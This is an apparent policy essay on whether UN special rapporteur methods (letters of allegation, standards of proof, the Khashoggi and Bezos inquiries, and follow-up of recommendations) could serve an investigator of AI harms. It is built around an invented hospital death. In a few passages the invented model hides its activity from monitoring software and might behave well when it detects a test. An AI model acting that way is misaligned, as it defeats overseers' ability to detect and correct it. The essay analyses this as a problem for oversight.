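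These letters were mostly about social media, but AI developers are starting to attract complaints too. On 3 December 2026 the environmental law charity ClientEarth announced a complaint to the UN experts about the greenhouse gas emissions from OpenAI's data centres. ClientEarth wants the experts to clarify OpenAI's responsibilities on climate change and what the company must tell the public. Woollacott (2026), in *Lawyers challenge OpenAI with complaint to the UN Human Rights Council*, names Leitmotiv as a second complainant. The experts now have to decide whether to write to OpenAI. If they do, they will mainly be interpreting standards, which is easier to do from Geneva than finding out why a particular system failed.

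CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, also wrote to governments and AI developers in September 2026, warning of "unprecedented risks". But Türk is a UN official, not a special rapporteur, and he was appealing to a whole industry. A company can easily ignore or welcome a general appeal without disclosing anything.

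### A letter to an AI developer

In the invented hospital case, the dead woman's family could complain under the UN's current rules, because they are directly affected and would have her medical records or could ask for them. The model's disguised activity is harder to report because nobody outside the company knows about it. An employee could complain, since the rules accept anyone with direct knowledge, but would take a considerable risk. The investigator should therefore be free to send a letter without first receiving a complaint, and should always include at least one question broad enough to bring out problems that no outsider has heard of.

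Sixty days is also too long to wait if the company deletes its logs after thirty. The investigator would do better to write twice. The first letter, sent within a day or two of learning about the death, would ask the company only to preserve the model and its records and to confirm within three days that it had done so. It would serve much the same purpose as an urgent appeal. The second letter would set out the allegation and give the company 60 days to answer questions such as these:

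1. When did your company learn of the death, and from whom?
2. Which version of the model was the hospital using that day? Have you changed or withdrawn it since?
3. Did the system receive the correct oxygen reading? If it did, why did it rank the patient last?
4. Had anyone, inside or outside the company, reported a similar error before? Please give the date of each report and say what you did about it.
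5. Did you know that the hospital was using the model to rank emergency patients? Did your terms allow it?
6. What tests had you run for this kind of use, and which results did you share with the hospital?
7. Have you found any other unexpected behaviour in this version of the model since its release, whether or not you think it is connected with the death?
8. Which authorities and which other customers have you told, and when?
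9. Which relevant records have you kept, and which no longer exist?
10. What have you told the family? Have you asked them to keep anything confidential?

Most of these questions deliberately call for a date, a name or a yes or no. A company can answer "What safeguards do you have in place?" with three pages about its commitment to safety, which would count as immaterial under Piccone's scheme. It is much harder to be vague about the date of an earlier complaint. The seventh question is the broad one. If the company answered no and the disguised activity later came to light, the investigator would have a false statement in writing. A senior executive should sign the reply so that a named person is responsible for it.

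The investigator should write to the hospital on the same day with matching questions. UN experts already send similar letters to several parties when a problem involves more than one. If the developer said it had warned the hospital not to use the model for emergency patients, and the hospital said it had received no such warning, the investigator would know which document to ask for next. Neither reply would prove anything alone, and the investigator would still need the technical records to check the answers about the model.

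### What a company risks by not answering

At present, a company risks very little by not answering a letter of allegation. The UN publishes the letter without a reply, and the experts may issue a press release. Meta ignored two letters before it answered one, and it does not seem to have suffered for it. A company can also have good reasons not to reply, since the family might sue and any lawyer would warn that the reply could become evidence against the company.

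An AI developer might lose more by ignoring a letter than a social media platform would, because silence, like refusing a visit, could worry its customers and insurers. A hospital considering the same system would want to know why the company had not said whether it had seen the error before. Silence would also leave the family's account as the only one on the public record. Lawyers can use that record. ClientEarth hopes a favourable response from the UN experts would help it hold AI companies to account in court.

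The Working Group on Arbitrary Detention has a better way to discourage silence. It gives a government 90 days to comment on a case and sends any reply to the complainant, who can respond to it. The group can then issue its opinion even if the government hasn't replied, so the government has a clear reason to give its side. Piccone found that in 189 of the group's opinions, from the same period as his main study, governments had failed to respond in only 20 per cent of cases, compared with more than half for the individual experts. The procedure may not account for the whole difference, since it is easier to say why someone is in prison than to answer a complaint about, for example, a whole country's housing.

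An AI investigator could copy this without any legal powers. The letter to the developer would state the date the investigator intended to publish a provisional account of the death, with or without the company's help. The account would list every question the company had not answered. The investigator should not treat silence as an admission, because a company may be following its lawyers' advice. If the company did reply, the family would see its answers before publication and could point out anything that did not match what the hospital had told them.

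## Establishing facts without power to compel evidence

Even when a government or company answers a letter, the investigator has to decide whether the answer is true. Unlike a court, a special rapporteur can't order the original documents or punish a witness for lying, so readers have to judge a finding by how the rapporteur reached it: who the sources were, whether they agreed with each other, what the accused said in reply and how sure the rapporteur claims to be.

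### Sources and standards of proof

An expert can send a letter based on what ISHR calls "credible information", but needs much more evidence to find publicly that a state killed someone. The expert normally collects accounts from independent sources, so two witnesses who heard the same story from the same neighbour count as one source. The expert normally also compares the accounts with documents, images and physical evidence, and puts the allegation to the accused.

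The expert also has to choose a standard of proof, meaning how sure to be before presenting something as a finding. UN investigators often use "reasonable grounds to believe", as the mission on the Minab school strike did. Lawyers usually consider this lower than the standard in civil or criminal courts. The invented hospital death shows how much more evidence each higher standard requires.

| Standard | What it requires | What might meet it in the hospital case |
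|---|---|---|
| Credible information | A plausible, specific claim that justifies asking questions | The family's account and the patient's medical record |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Enough reliable evidence for a sensible person to think it happened | A nurse who saw the ranking, a photograph of the screen and a similar complaint from another hospital |
| Balance of probabilities (most civil cases) | More likely than not | Logs showing that the model received the correct oxygen reading, and tests that reproduce the error |
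| Beyond reasonable doubt (criminal cases) | No reasonable alternative explanation | All of the above, plus proof that a particular manager knew of the danger and had the state of mind that the offence requires |

A lower standard of proof is defensible for an expert who cannot imprison anyone or award damages. It also lets the expert report a finding while it might still protect someone. But a finding can ruin a reputation whatever standard the expert used, and people who read only the headline will not know which standard that was.

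Special rapporteurs have little time for investigating, and each usually relies on one or two staff from the UN human rights office (OHCHR). After the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, Turkish investigators reportedly screened 3,500 hours of camera footage, which would have taken one person about 437 eight-hour days. A rapporteur therefore spends much of an inquiry checking what other people have collected, and depends on their willingness to share it.

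### The Khashoggi inquiry

On 2 October 2018, Saudi officials killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi who wrote for The Washington Post, inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he could not start a criminal investigation without a mandate from the Security Council or the General Assembly, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Rights Expert Independently Investigates Khashoggi Murder* (2019) points out that his predecessors had launched inquiries on their own authority.

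In January 2019 Agnès Callamard, then special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, announced an inquiry into the killing of Jamal Khashoggi under her existing mandate. Two legal advisers worked with her, and a senior barrister, a consultant on major crimes and a professor of forensic medicine also helped. She went to Türkiye twice, and to Washington, Ottawa, Paris, London and Berlin. Saudi Arabia never answered her request to visit, though it promised to reply to her written questions by 30 May. In June she published her full findings in the UN Human Rights Council's *Annex to the Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2019).

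Agnès Callamard's most important evidence on the killing of Jamal Khashoggi came from Turkish intelligence, which had recordings of conversations inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Türkiye said it had at least seven hours of recordings, but it let her team hear only 45 minutes, including the killing itself. She could bring her own interpreter, but could not copy the recordings or keep a transcript, and Turkish officials asked the team not to take notes. Without copies, she could not examine the data showing when and how the recordings were made, so she could not authenticate them. Instead, she got informal opinions from other people who had heard them, including representatives of foreign governments. Turkish officials identified one sound as a saw, but she and her colleagues could not tell whether it was.

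Callamard acknowledged these limits and the risk of confirmation bias in a case that the press had covered for months. She used media reports mainly to corroborate what her team had gathered independently. She treated an allegation as credible if there was "a reasonable basis to believe" that the event had happened, a test she took from a UN panel on Sri Lanka. Many of her witnesses wanted to remain anonymous, so readers have to take their accounts on trust.

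She considered four explanations:

- the team had planned to kill him from the start
- it had planned to kidnap him, and to kill him if that failed
- he had died by accident during a kidnapping
- the team had decided to kill him once it was in the consulate

The 15-man team included a forensic doctor, who was recorded thirteen minutes before Khashoggi arrived discussing how to cut up a body. Another member posed as Khashoggi afterwards, wearing his clothes and a false beard. The team would hardly have needed a double to take him home, but one would help hide his death. Callamard heard no surprise on the recording after the struggle, and no attempt to revive him. She concluded that the killing was premeditated, but could not determine whether the team had meant to kill him within minutes of his arrival.

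Callamard's firmest conclusion, that Saudi Arabia was responsible for an extrajudicial killing, depended least on secret evidence. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they disobey orders. Saudi Arabia had by then admitted that its officials killed Khashoggi in the consulate, so Callamard could reach this conclusion without the recordings and without knowing who gave the order.

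She was more cautious about individuals, finding credible evidence that warranted further investigation of senior officials, including Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, but drawing no conclusion about guilt. UrduPoint's *UN Rapporteur Suggests Creating International Team Of Investigators For Khashoggi Case* quotes her asking Guterres for a team of criminal investigators to do "what I was not able to do". She wanted the team to find out who had ordered the crime and where the body was. According to UN News, Guterres's office replied that the power to launch such an investigation lay with member states.

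Her wording was not always so careful. She wrote that Saudi officials could not have destroyed evidence "without the Crown Prince's awareness", but she inferred this from his control of the government and had no direct evidence of what he knew. She was more careful elsewhere, listing leaks attributed to the CIA without treating them as proof and saying she could not substantiate a Turkish claim that the Saudis had repainted parts of the consulate. The Saudi minister Adel al-Jubeir nevertheless accused her of "clear contradictions and unfounded allegations", according to Asia Times.

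Press summaries also left out some of her caution. CNN's *Jamal Khashoggi Fast Facts* describes her as finding credible evidence that the crown prince "bears responsibility" for the death, which is a stronger claim than saying that someone should investigate whether he does.

In February 2021 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, went further. Its assessment, *Assessing the Saudi Government's Role in the Killing of Jamal Khashoggi*, concluded that the Crown Prince had approved an operation to "capture or kill" Khashoggi. It cited his control of the security services, his support for violence against dissidents abroad, and the involvement of a close adviser and seven members of his personal protective force. The published version contains no recorded order. The assessment strengthens the case against him, but it isn't fully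 independent confirmation, because the agencies reasoned much as Callamard had, from how power works in Saudi Arabia.

The American agencies were more certain than Callamard about the Crown Prince's role, but less certain that the killing was premeditated. They did not know how far in advance officials had decided to harm Khashoggi, or whether the men involved knew that he would die.

Later court cases did not resolve the difference. Saudi Arabia convicted eight people in a closed trial. In April 2022 a Turkish court suspended its trial of 26 absent Saudi suspects and sent the case to Saudi Arabia (Los Angeles Times, *Turkish court transfers trial in Jamal Khashoggi killing to Saudi Arabia*, 2022). That December an American judge ruled that the Crown Prince had legal immunity and dismissed a lawsuit against him, according to the Free Speech Project at Georgetown University. The Crown Prince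 denies personal involvement.

### The Bezos phone statement

In January 2020 Callamard took on a more technical case with David Kaye, then special rapporteur on freedom of expression. In *UN experts call for investigation into allegations that Saudi Crown Prince involved*, Callamard and Kaye (2020) said they had information suggesting that someone had used the Crown Prince's WhatsApp account to hack the phone of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and owner of The Washington Post. They called on the United States and other authorities to investigate immediately.

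According to The Daily Star's *UN experts demand immediate probe*, they relied on a 17-page report that Bezos had reportedly commissioned from FTI Consulting, a firm in Washington. FTI concluded with "medium to high confidence" that a video file sent from the account on 1 May 2018 had compromised the phone.

The firm did find that the phone's outgoing data rose within hours of the video's arrival, from an average of 430 kilobytes a day to 126 megabytes, and stayed very high for months. In November the same account sent Bezos a photograph of a woman who resembled Lauren Sanchez, with whom he was having an affair that the press had not yet reported.

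But FTI found no malware, according to Vice's *Here Is the Technical Report Suggesting Saudi Arabia’s Prince Hacked Jeff Bezos’*. The video had come with an encrypted downloader that FTI could not open. The firm noted that it still needed to bypass Apple's restrictions on the phone to examine the full file system, and the report does not show that it did. Sarah Edwards, who teaches mobile forensics, told Vice that good state-sponsored malware would be in that file system. She estimated that the work described would have given investigators only about half of what they needed.

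CyberScoop's *The big questions from FTI's report on the Jeff Bezos hack* collects more basic doubts from other specialists. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, which investigates digital espionage, thought FTI should have had enough information to decrypt the downloader. Matt Green, a Johns Hopkins computer scientist, said the keys should have been on the phone. Craig Williams of the security group Cisco Talos noted that the baseline of 430 kilobytes was less than the background traffic of most phones. If the baseline was too low, the later jump would look larger than it was. Rob Graham, a security expert, saw unexplained anomalies and incomplete forensics, but nothing to suggest a hack. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, found the circumstantial evidence "reasonably compelling" and wanted WhatsApp and Apple to help examine it.

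The experts also published a percentage that was roughly a hundred times too high. They gave the largest spike in outgoing data as 4.6 gigabytes, or 106,032,045 per cent above the baseline, but an increase from 430 kilobytes to 4.6 gigabytes is about 1.07 million per cent. The mistake suggests that nobody had checked the technical material closely before it went out under the authority of two UN experts, though it does not show that the phone wasn't hacked.

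The experts were also inconsistent about how certain they were. They wrote of the Crown Prince's "possible involvement", called the hacking "alleged" and added "if true", but further down they stated that "the hacking of Mr. Bezos' phone occurred" in the same period as attacks on Khashoggi's associates. They also wrote that FTI thought the intrusion had probably involved spyware such as Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. According to Vice, FTI wrote only that such tools were capable of it. NSO denied any involvement. The experts did not mention in their main statement that FTI had found no malware, though they published technical annexes with it.

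The experts' reasoning was also partly circular. They argued that Saudi Arabia's record of targeting its critics made the hacking more believable, and that the hacking strengthened the case for investigating the Crown Prince's role in Khashoggi's death, which was part of that record. Each claim can give the other some support, but the hacking adds little to the case for an investigation until someone has established it independently.

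The allegation against the Crown Prince also had several steps. Someone had to have hacked the phone, the video had to have been the means, and he had to have sent it or known about it. Suppose that each step was 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Three fairly strong steps would then make the whole allegation barely more likely than not. The percentages are invented, but any finding that depends on a chain of technical and human events has this problem.

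The experts were only asking for an investigation, which requires much less evidence than a finding of guilt, but many people took their request as a finding. PBS's *What we know and don't about the alleged Bezos phone hack* promotes a segment on "why the UN thinks" the crown prince helped hack the phone, although the "UN" was two unpaid experts. The same explainer answers "Not at all" to the question of whether the forensic findings were conclusive.

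More legal power would not have fixed most of these problems. The phone belonged to Bezos, who had every reason to cooperate and had taken the report to the experts himself, according to MIT Technology Review's *UN calls for investigation of Saudis allegedly hacking Jeff Bezos*. The experts could have asked him to let a second laboratory examine the phone before they commented publicly.

### What witnesses can tell an AI investigator

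In the hospital case, an investigator could find out a good deal without the developer's help. The medical record would show when the patient arrived and her oxygen level. A nurse could describe the ranking and what the staff did about it. The hospital could produce its contract and name the people who approved the system. If another hospital had emailed the developer to warn it about a similar error, that hospital would probably have a copy of the email.

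An investigator without power to compel evidence might still be able to make a finding about the company, even if nobody could say which manager was to blame. Agnès Callamard could hold Saudi Arabia responsible for Jamal Khashoggi's killing without knowing who ordered it. Similarly, an investigator could conclude that a developer had kept selling a system after a warning without knowing who had read the warning. The rule that makes states answerable for their officials does not apply to companies, but national laws often make employers answerable for what staff do in their jobs. A finding about the chief executive would be harder, but the investigator might get further than Callamard did because former engineers can speak more freely than Saudi agents.

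Witnesses would be much less help with the technical cause. The model might have received the correct oxygen reading and misinterpreted it, or a faulty connection might have sent it the wrong number. People in the waiting room couldn't tell which had happened. The investigator would need the record of the model's inputs and outputs, which might exist only on the developer's servers. Callamard could reconstruct the killing in such detail because a rival government had recorded it, and an AI investigator can't count on having similar evidence.

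The developer might offer a report from its own consultants instead of the logs. The investigator should accept it, but treat it as the company's evidence and ask for the raw data behind it. A second specialist should check the method and the arithmetic. If the company refuses to share the data, the investigator should state this in the published finding, for example: "The developer's consultants concluded that the hospital sent a wrong reading, but we could not check this because they did not show us the logs." If this caveat appeared only in an annex, journalists would quote the conclusion without it.

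The investigator should also state the standard of proof for each finding, because a single standard for the whole report would make the weakest finding seem as well supported as the strongest. For example, the evidence might show on the balance of probabilities that the system ranked the patient last, and give reasonable grounds to believe that the company had received an earlier warning, but leave the cause of the error unknown.

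### Whether refusal counts as evidence

A supporter of the rapporteur model could reply that the missing logs are informative. If a company refuses to show records that could clear it, people may reasonably suspect that the records would incriminate it. Similarly, when a party to a court case destroys or withholds evidence it had a duty to produce, a judge may allow an "adverse inference", an assumption that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. Without such a rule, a guilty party would benefit from hiding evidence.

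Callamard used a version of this argument. Saudi Arabia said that it had been investigating during the two weeks before it let Turkish investigators into the consulate. She wrote that the burden was on Saudi Arabia to demonstrate this and produce the evidence it claimed to have collected. She had good grounds for suspicion:

- Seventeen Saudi officials came to Istanbul after the killing, and some worked in the consulate late into the night.
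- Cleaners arrived on the morning of 15 October, and the Turkish investigators got in that evening.
- The Saudis gave the investigators about six hours there, allowed them only to take swabs, and later stopped them draining a well at the consul's residence.
- The official Saudi account changed from Khashoggi walking out alive to a fatal fight, and then to a premeditated murder by rogue officials.

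The investigators' chemical tests found few traces of blood. Callamard noted that this could mean that someone had cleaned the rooms, that the killers had taken precautions against leaving blood, or both. She concluded that the cleaning and the restrictions amounted to obstruction.

But Türkiye also withheld more than six hours of recordings, and that is no reason to think it helped kill Khashoggi. It may have wanted to protect its intelligence methods, especially since Callamard thought its monitoring of the consulate had probably violated the treaty on consular relations. A party may withhold evidence for reasons unrelated to the investigator's question. Silence is often even less informative. Most of the governments that the torture rapporteur approached never replied to him, so Saudi Arabia's failure to answer Callamard's request for a visit was hardly unusual.

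How strongly a refusal suggests guilt depends on how much more often guilty parties refuse than innocent ones. Imagine 1,000 incidents like the hospital death, with the model at fault in 300. Suppose developers withhold the logs in 90 per cent of those cases, and in 60 per cent of the other 700 because their lawyers tell them to.

| Invented figures | Model at fault (300) | Model not at fault (700) | Chance of fault, given this conduct |
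|---|---|---|---|
| Developer withholds the logs | 270 | 420 | 270 ÷ 690, or 39% |
| Developer deletes the logs after being told to keep them | 60 | 14 | 60 ÷ 74, or 81% |

A refusal would raise the chance that the model was at fault only from 30 to 39 per cent. The second row is based on the assumption that developers delete the logs in 20 per cent of the cases where the model was at fault and 2 per cent of the others. Deletion would then be strong evidence of fault, because few innocent developers would do it. A plain refusal would also be stronger evidence if most developers routinely shared their logs after a death.

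An AI investigator should publish every refusal to provide evidence, but draw an adverse inference only if the company had the record, was specifically asked to keep it, and gave no sound reason for withholding it. Client confidentiality, for example, is a poor reason if the investigator has offered to read the logs on the company's own machines. The inference should also be limited to what the record would have settled. Missing logs might justify rejecting a company's claim that a hospital sent a wrong reading, but not a conclusion about whether the company's executives knew of earlier errors.

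Even a justified inference would not explain what went wrong. If the developer deleted the logs after receiving the preservation letter, the family could reasonably believe it was hiding something. Other hospitals using the same model would still not know whether to switch it off or check their oxygen sensors.

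## What happens to recommendations after the report

In the invented hospital case, an investigation would make patients elsewhere safer only if somebody acted on its findings. Special rapporteurs therefore end their visit reports with recommendations. The first two experts on water and sanitation, for example, made 398 recommendations to 23 countries, or about 17 per country. Governments carry out some recommendations, but the UN has no routine way of checking which, and nobody publishes the overall share carried out.

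### From the Council to the courts

The Human Rights Council first debates a recommendation when the expert presents the report, sometimes more than a year after the visit. Piccone found these debates brief and easily overshadowed by other business, and most governments never filed an official response. Local activists cared more about the press conference at the end of the visit, because the final report arrived late and rarely in their own language.

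The recommendation also goes into the Universal Human Rights Index, a public database. The UN Human Rights Council says UN staff use the index in their work in each country. Anyone can look up what an expert told a government to do, but the index has no data on whether the government did it. The Secretary-General also draws the Council's attention to the experts' reports in a yearly document. Ten of the 22 pages of the UN Human Rights Council's *Conclusions and recommendations of the special procedures* (2026) are an annex listing the previous year's reports by title or theme.

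States can raise a rapporteur's recommendation again in the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine each other's human rights records every four to five years. The state under review then either accepts the recommendation or merely notes it. UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014) found that two and a half years after the first reviews, governments had acted at least partly on 48 per cent of all recommendations and on 55 per cent of those they had accepted. Governments probably find it easiest to accept what they already intend to do, so the higher figure doesn't show that acceptance made them act. These recommendations also came from other states, so the figures are a poor guide to how often governments follow a rapporteur's advice.

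Courts, parliaments and campaigners can make a recommendation harder to ignore. In 2024 the experts submitted legal briefs to several courts, including the supreme courts of India and the United States, on issues such as homelessness and mandatory life sentences. A judge who agrees with a brief can issue an order that the government must obey. A member of parliament can ask a minister why nothing has happened since the visit. Campaigners can keep asking for years, and much of the follow-up depends on them.

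### Why the UN seldom checks

An expert who wants to see whether a prison has improved needs a second invitation from the government. ISHR's *Follow-up*, part of an online course, notes that this can be very hard to get, especially after a critical report. With only one visit a year, the expert would also have trouble justifying a return to a country when others have never had a visit. Some experts go back unofficially or as academics, but then they can't publish a report with new recommendations. Experts also have too few staff to monitor many individual cases for long.

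Weak follow-up is an old complaint. Limon, in *Special Procedure implementation and follow-up*, described follow-up in 2014 as "negligible", and experts whom he and Piccone interviewed called it "one of our weakest links". That year 38 states suggested that experts who could not return to a country should send questionnaires, and that governments should report voluntarily on their own progress. ILGA (2026), a federation of LGBTI organisations, still writes that recommendations from UN human rights bodies are far too often "under-implemented or ignored altogether".

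The experts seem to follow up with governments more than they used to. They followed up 158 communications in 2018, according to the UN Human Rights Council, and issued 292 follow-up communications in 2024. But the 2024 figure includes press releases, and the 2018 figure may not. Neither figure measures whether anyone acted as a result.

A few mandates have done more than others to follow up on their recommendations. When Piccone was writing, the experts on torture, executions and housing were sending questionnaires to countries they or their predecessors had visited, and publishing the results. The experts on internally displaced people and on indigenous peoples had made the most return visits. Those on internally displaced people, for example, went to Georgia in 2000, 2005 and 2008.

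Following up more than once is worthwhile because a government may later act on a recommendation it first rejected. After visiting Spain in 2003, the special rapporteur on torture recommended video cameras in all interrogation rooms. The government's 80-page response disputed nearly every recommendation and argued that the cameras were not feasible. In a 2007 follow-up, the government said it was looking into them. By 2008 it had ordered cameras for the detention areas of police and Civil Guard stations.

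A rapporteur can also ask bodies other than the government about its response to recommendations. In March 2017 the UK Government acknowledged, in *Human Rights Council 34* (2017), a report on Northern Ireland by the special rapporteur on truth, justice and reparation. The rapporteur's office later sent out a questionnaire about the report's recommendations, including whether a planned unit for investigating deaths in the Troubles was independent enough. The Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission, a public body that monitors the government, sent its own answers in its *Follow up report on country visits* (2021). A second account is useful because a ministry may count a draft law as progress when the people waiting for it do not.

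### How many recommendations governments carry out

No one knows what share of special rapporteurs' recommendations governments carry out. The best evidence since 2015 comes from Léo Heller, then special rapporteur on water and sanitation, who in 2018 began reviewing the results of his own country visits. UN-Water's *Special Rapporteur follow-up of official country visits* lists the first five countries as Botswana, El Salvador, Mexico, Portugal and Tajikistan. He later added India and Mongolia. Without returning to these countries, he rated progress on each recommendation two to three years after his original report.

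| Progress on Heller's recommendations | Share |
|---|---|
| Good | 7% |
| Ongoing | 31% |
| Limited, not started or going backwards | More than 50% |
| Impossible to assess | 6% |

Governments had made good progress on about one recommendation in fourteen, and had work under way on nearly a third. They did worst on recommendations about money, where only a quarter showed good or ongoing progress. They also did poorly on recommendations for new laws and regulation, though some of these might have succeeded later, since two or three years is a short time to pass a law.

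The study covers one subject in seven countries, all of which were willing to invite Heller. He was also in effect judging how they responded to his own advice, and another assessor might have been stricter about what counted as "ongoing".

The study also cannot show what caused the progress. If a ministry was already planning to test drinking water more often and Heller happened to recommend it, the ministry would still get a good rating. As with the letters, there was no comparison group, which here would have been similar countries without a visit. Piccone thought it "virtually impossible" to establish precisely how far a government's action resulted from an expert's recommendation, and looked for cases in which officials or victims credited the expert.

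Sometimes the connection between a rapporteur's work and a government's action is fairly clear. Jorge Bustamante, then special rapporteur on migrants, learned of a secret agreement between Indonesia and Malaysia that let Malaysian employers take Indonesian workers' identity documents. Officials denied that the agreement existed, then threatened to retaliate if he mentioned it. He published it anyway, and the officials annulled it. The timing would be hard to explain without him. But a few officials could cancel this one document, whereas most of Heller's recommendations needed budgets, laws or new institutions.

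### Northern Ireland and the conditions for action

The most successful follow-up that Piccone describes took place in Northern Ireland. A coalition led by the NGO British Irish Rights Watch helped Param Cumaraswamy, then special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, prepare for his visit. It then campaigned for his recommendations, and after six years the authorities had carried out all but one.

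Cumaraswamy visited in 1997, and the 1998 peace agreement led to wider reviews of policing and criminal justice, so some of the changes might have come without him. The campaigners probably needed the peace process as much as the report. But the coalition had a UN expert's list of rules to change for defence lawyers, which a peace process alone would not have provided, and it kept asking about that list.

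Piccone's interviews and field visits suggest that governments are more likely to act under these conditions:

- The recommendation is specific, with solid evidence behind it.
- A sympathetic official or leading member of parliament takes it up.
- Organised local groups campaign for it after the expert has left.
- The visit comes at a time of change, such as the end of a conflict or of authoritarian rule.

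He also mentions a free press, support from UN staff and the expert's tone. One senior official told him that a report which left out the government's side went "into the trash". These conditions are the informed opinions of people who took part, and nobody has tested them against a large set of successes and failures. They are still plausible, and the example of the Spanish cameras fits at least the first one.

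### Which conditions hold for an AI developer

Specific recommendations should work even better with a developer than with a government. An investigator can write one as a test that the AI system either passes or fails, which is rarely possible for a recommendation about a country's courts. The developer can also act much faster, because it does not need a vote in parliament to change its software, and an engineer might correct a fault in days.

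A willing insider would matter just as much. The engineer who already wanted to fix the fault before the death may need an outside report to persuade the sales department. But engineers change jobs often, so someone needs to be responsible for the recommendation and pass that responsibility on to their successor.

Timing is harder, because six years of advocacy would come too late for a model that its developer replaces within months. The developer could withdraw the faulty version and declare the matter closed, even if the next version had the same fault. A fix can also disappear by accident when engineers retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, whereas the Spanish government would have had to remove the cameras deliberately.

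Organised pressure from the people affected is the condition least likely to hold. In Northern Ireland, lawyers and families knew what had happened to them and could find each other. Patients whom an AI system ranked too low may live hundreds of miles apart, and most would not know that software had ranked them. The dead woman's family might campaign for years, but the people they were trying to persuade could easily wait for a single family to give up.

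The hospital could partly make up for this by searching its records for other patients with low oxygen levels whom the system had placed near the bottom, and telling them or their families. Other hospitals that use the system have a strong reason to want the fault fixed, and they could also put pressure on the developer, which wants them to renew their contracts.

### Following one recommendation to the end

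An AI investigator should therefore plan the follow-up before publishing the report. The investigator would keep a public register. For each recommendation it tracked, the register would list an owner at the company, a deadline, the proof that the company must supply, the date of an independent re-test and the current status. Tracking every recommendation in a long report this way would be too much work, so it would be sensible to select a few, as the Human Rights Committee does. According to ISHR, this committee, which monitors a UN treaty, generally selects two to four recommendations that are urgent or that a state can carry out within a year or two, and grades the state's progress on them.

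In the hospital case, "Improve the reliability of patient ranking" would be a poor recommendation because the developer could claim success after almost any change. A better one would be "Alert a nurse within one minute whenever a waiting patient's oxygen level is below 90 per cent, wherever the system ranks that patient." It specifies the result and lets the developer choose the method. It applies to every future version, and the developer can start work even if the investigator never finds out why the system misread the first patient.

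The register might then develop like this:

| Days after the report | What happens | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The investigator publishes the recommendation with a 30-day deadline | Awaiting answer |
| 10 | The developer accepts it and makes its head of medical products the owner | Accepted |
| 30 | The developer reports a fix and supplies a record of the change, its own test results and a list of hospitals that have installed it | Company reports a fix; not yet tested |
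| 40 | The investigator tests the system on 3,000 invented patients with low oxygen. It misses six, all with readings that staff had typed in by hand | Partly carried out |
| 60 | After a second fix, the system catches all of 3,000 new cases. Three of the 41 hospitals have not installed it | Carried out at 38 of 41 hospitals |
| 150 | The developer replaces the model | Re-test due |

The investigator would keep the test cases secret until the test, because a developer that had seen them could adjust the system to pass those cases but few others. The second round would need new cases for the same reason.

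The number of cases matters too. When a system passes every test, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible failure rate at about three divided by the number of tests:

3 ÷ 300 = 1 per cent

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1 per cent

Suppose the 41 hospitals together see 20,000 patients a year with low oxygen. After 300 perfect results, the system might still miss 200 of these patients a year. After 3,000, it might miss 20. The rule also assumes that the invented patients resemble real ones. If the investigator had left out readings that staff typed by hand, the first fix would have looked perfect.

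If the developer refused the re-test, the status would stay at "Company reports a fix; not yet tested", and every hospital could see it. A hospital might also let the investigator test its own installation, kept separate from real patients, because the test needs only the system's inputs and outputs. The hospital would first have to check that its contract allowed this.

A register of this kind would record whether the fix worked, but not whether the recommendation caused it. The developer may have started work on the fix the day after the death, before the investigator recommended it. The investigator could ask for the date of the first change and publish it, which would be fair to a company that had acted quickly. Anyone deciding whether to keep funding the investigator would care who deserved credit for the fix, though nurses and patients would not.

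The model's disguised activity would be much harder to follow up. The investigator could recommend that the developer stop the model from hiding its activity from the monitoring software, and could set a deadline. But a model that hides its activity might also behave well when it detects a test, so a clean result would prove less than it does for oxygen readings. The register should give this recommendation a status such as "No recurrence found", with the date and method of the last check, and should never mark it as carried out on the basis of one test.

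## Appointment, funding and political pressure

A hospital would trust the investigator's register only if it believed that nobody with a stake in the findings had chosen or was funding the investigator. Special rapporteurs do not easily meet this condition, because the states that choose them, renew their mandates and supply most of their money are also the main subject of their reports. UN rules on selection, conduct and legal immunity reduce the problem, but they offer less protection against budget cuts or against a government that blocks an expert's access to the banking system.

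### How the Council chooses an expert

The Human Rights Council fills each post through an open call. Governments, NGOs and national human rights institutions nominate candidates, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Human Rights Council Concludes its 61st Regular Session*, and people can also nominate themselves. Each of the UN's five regional groups supplies one member, usually an ambassador, to a Consultative Group that reads the applications, interviews a shortlist and recommends the best candidates. The President of the Council then consults the regional groups and proposes one candidate, whom the Council must approve.

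The five ambassadors serve in a personal capacity, but each still depends on a government for their next posting. Limon and Piccone thought the procedure was open to lobbying, but found that it was widely thought to give more weight to expertise than the old Commission had.

An expert's term lasts three years, and nobody can hold the same post for more than six. An expert in a second term therefore has little reason to please the states that vote on reappointments. The Council votes separately on whether to renew the mandate itself. In March 2026 it extended nine thematic mandates for three years and four country mandates for one year, so a country expert's post comes up for a vote far more often. It also appointed eleven new experts, including two Americans, although the United States had withdrawn from the Council.

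The experts are unpaid, which frees them from depending on the UN for their living but limits who can afford to do the job. In 2014, 56 per cent of the experts were academics. By place of work, 48 per cent were in Western countries and only 10 per cent each in Asia and Latin America. The experts' nationalities look better balanced. At the end of 2024, according to the UN Human Rights Council, about 20 per cent came from African states, 22 per cent from the Asia-Pacific group and 28 per cent from the group that includes Western Europe and North America. But these figures are based on nationality, so a Kenyan professor in London counts as African. Most of the people Limon and Piccone interviewed thought the lack of pay kept out candidates from developing countries. None of the interviewees wanted a full-time salary, and one suggestion was a modest monthly payment.

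### A code of conduct and a complaints procedure

When the Council replaced the Commission in 2006, its members argued about how much freedom the experts should have. Western and some Latin American states wanted to protect the experts' independence and saw uncooperative governments as the main problem. The African group, the Organisation of the Islamic Conference and the Non-Aligned Movement wanted more supervision. In 2007 Algeria submitted a draft code of conduct on behalf of the African group, and the Council adopted a code that June.

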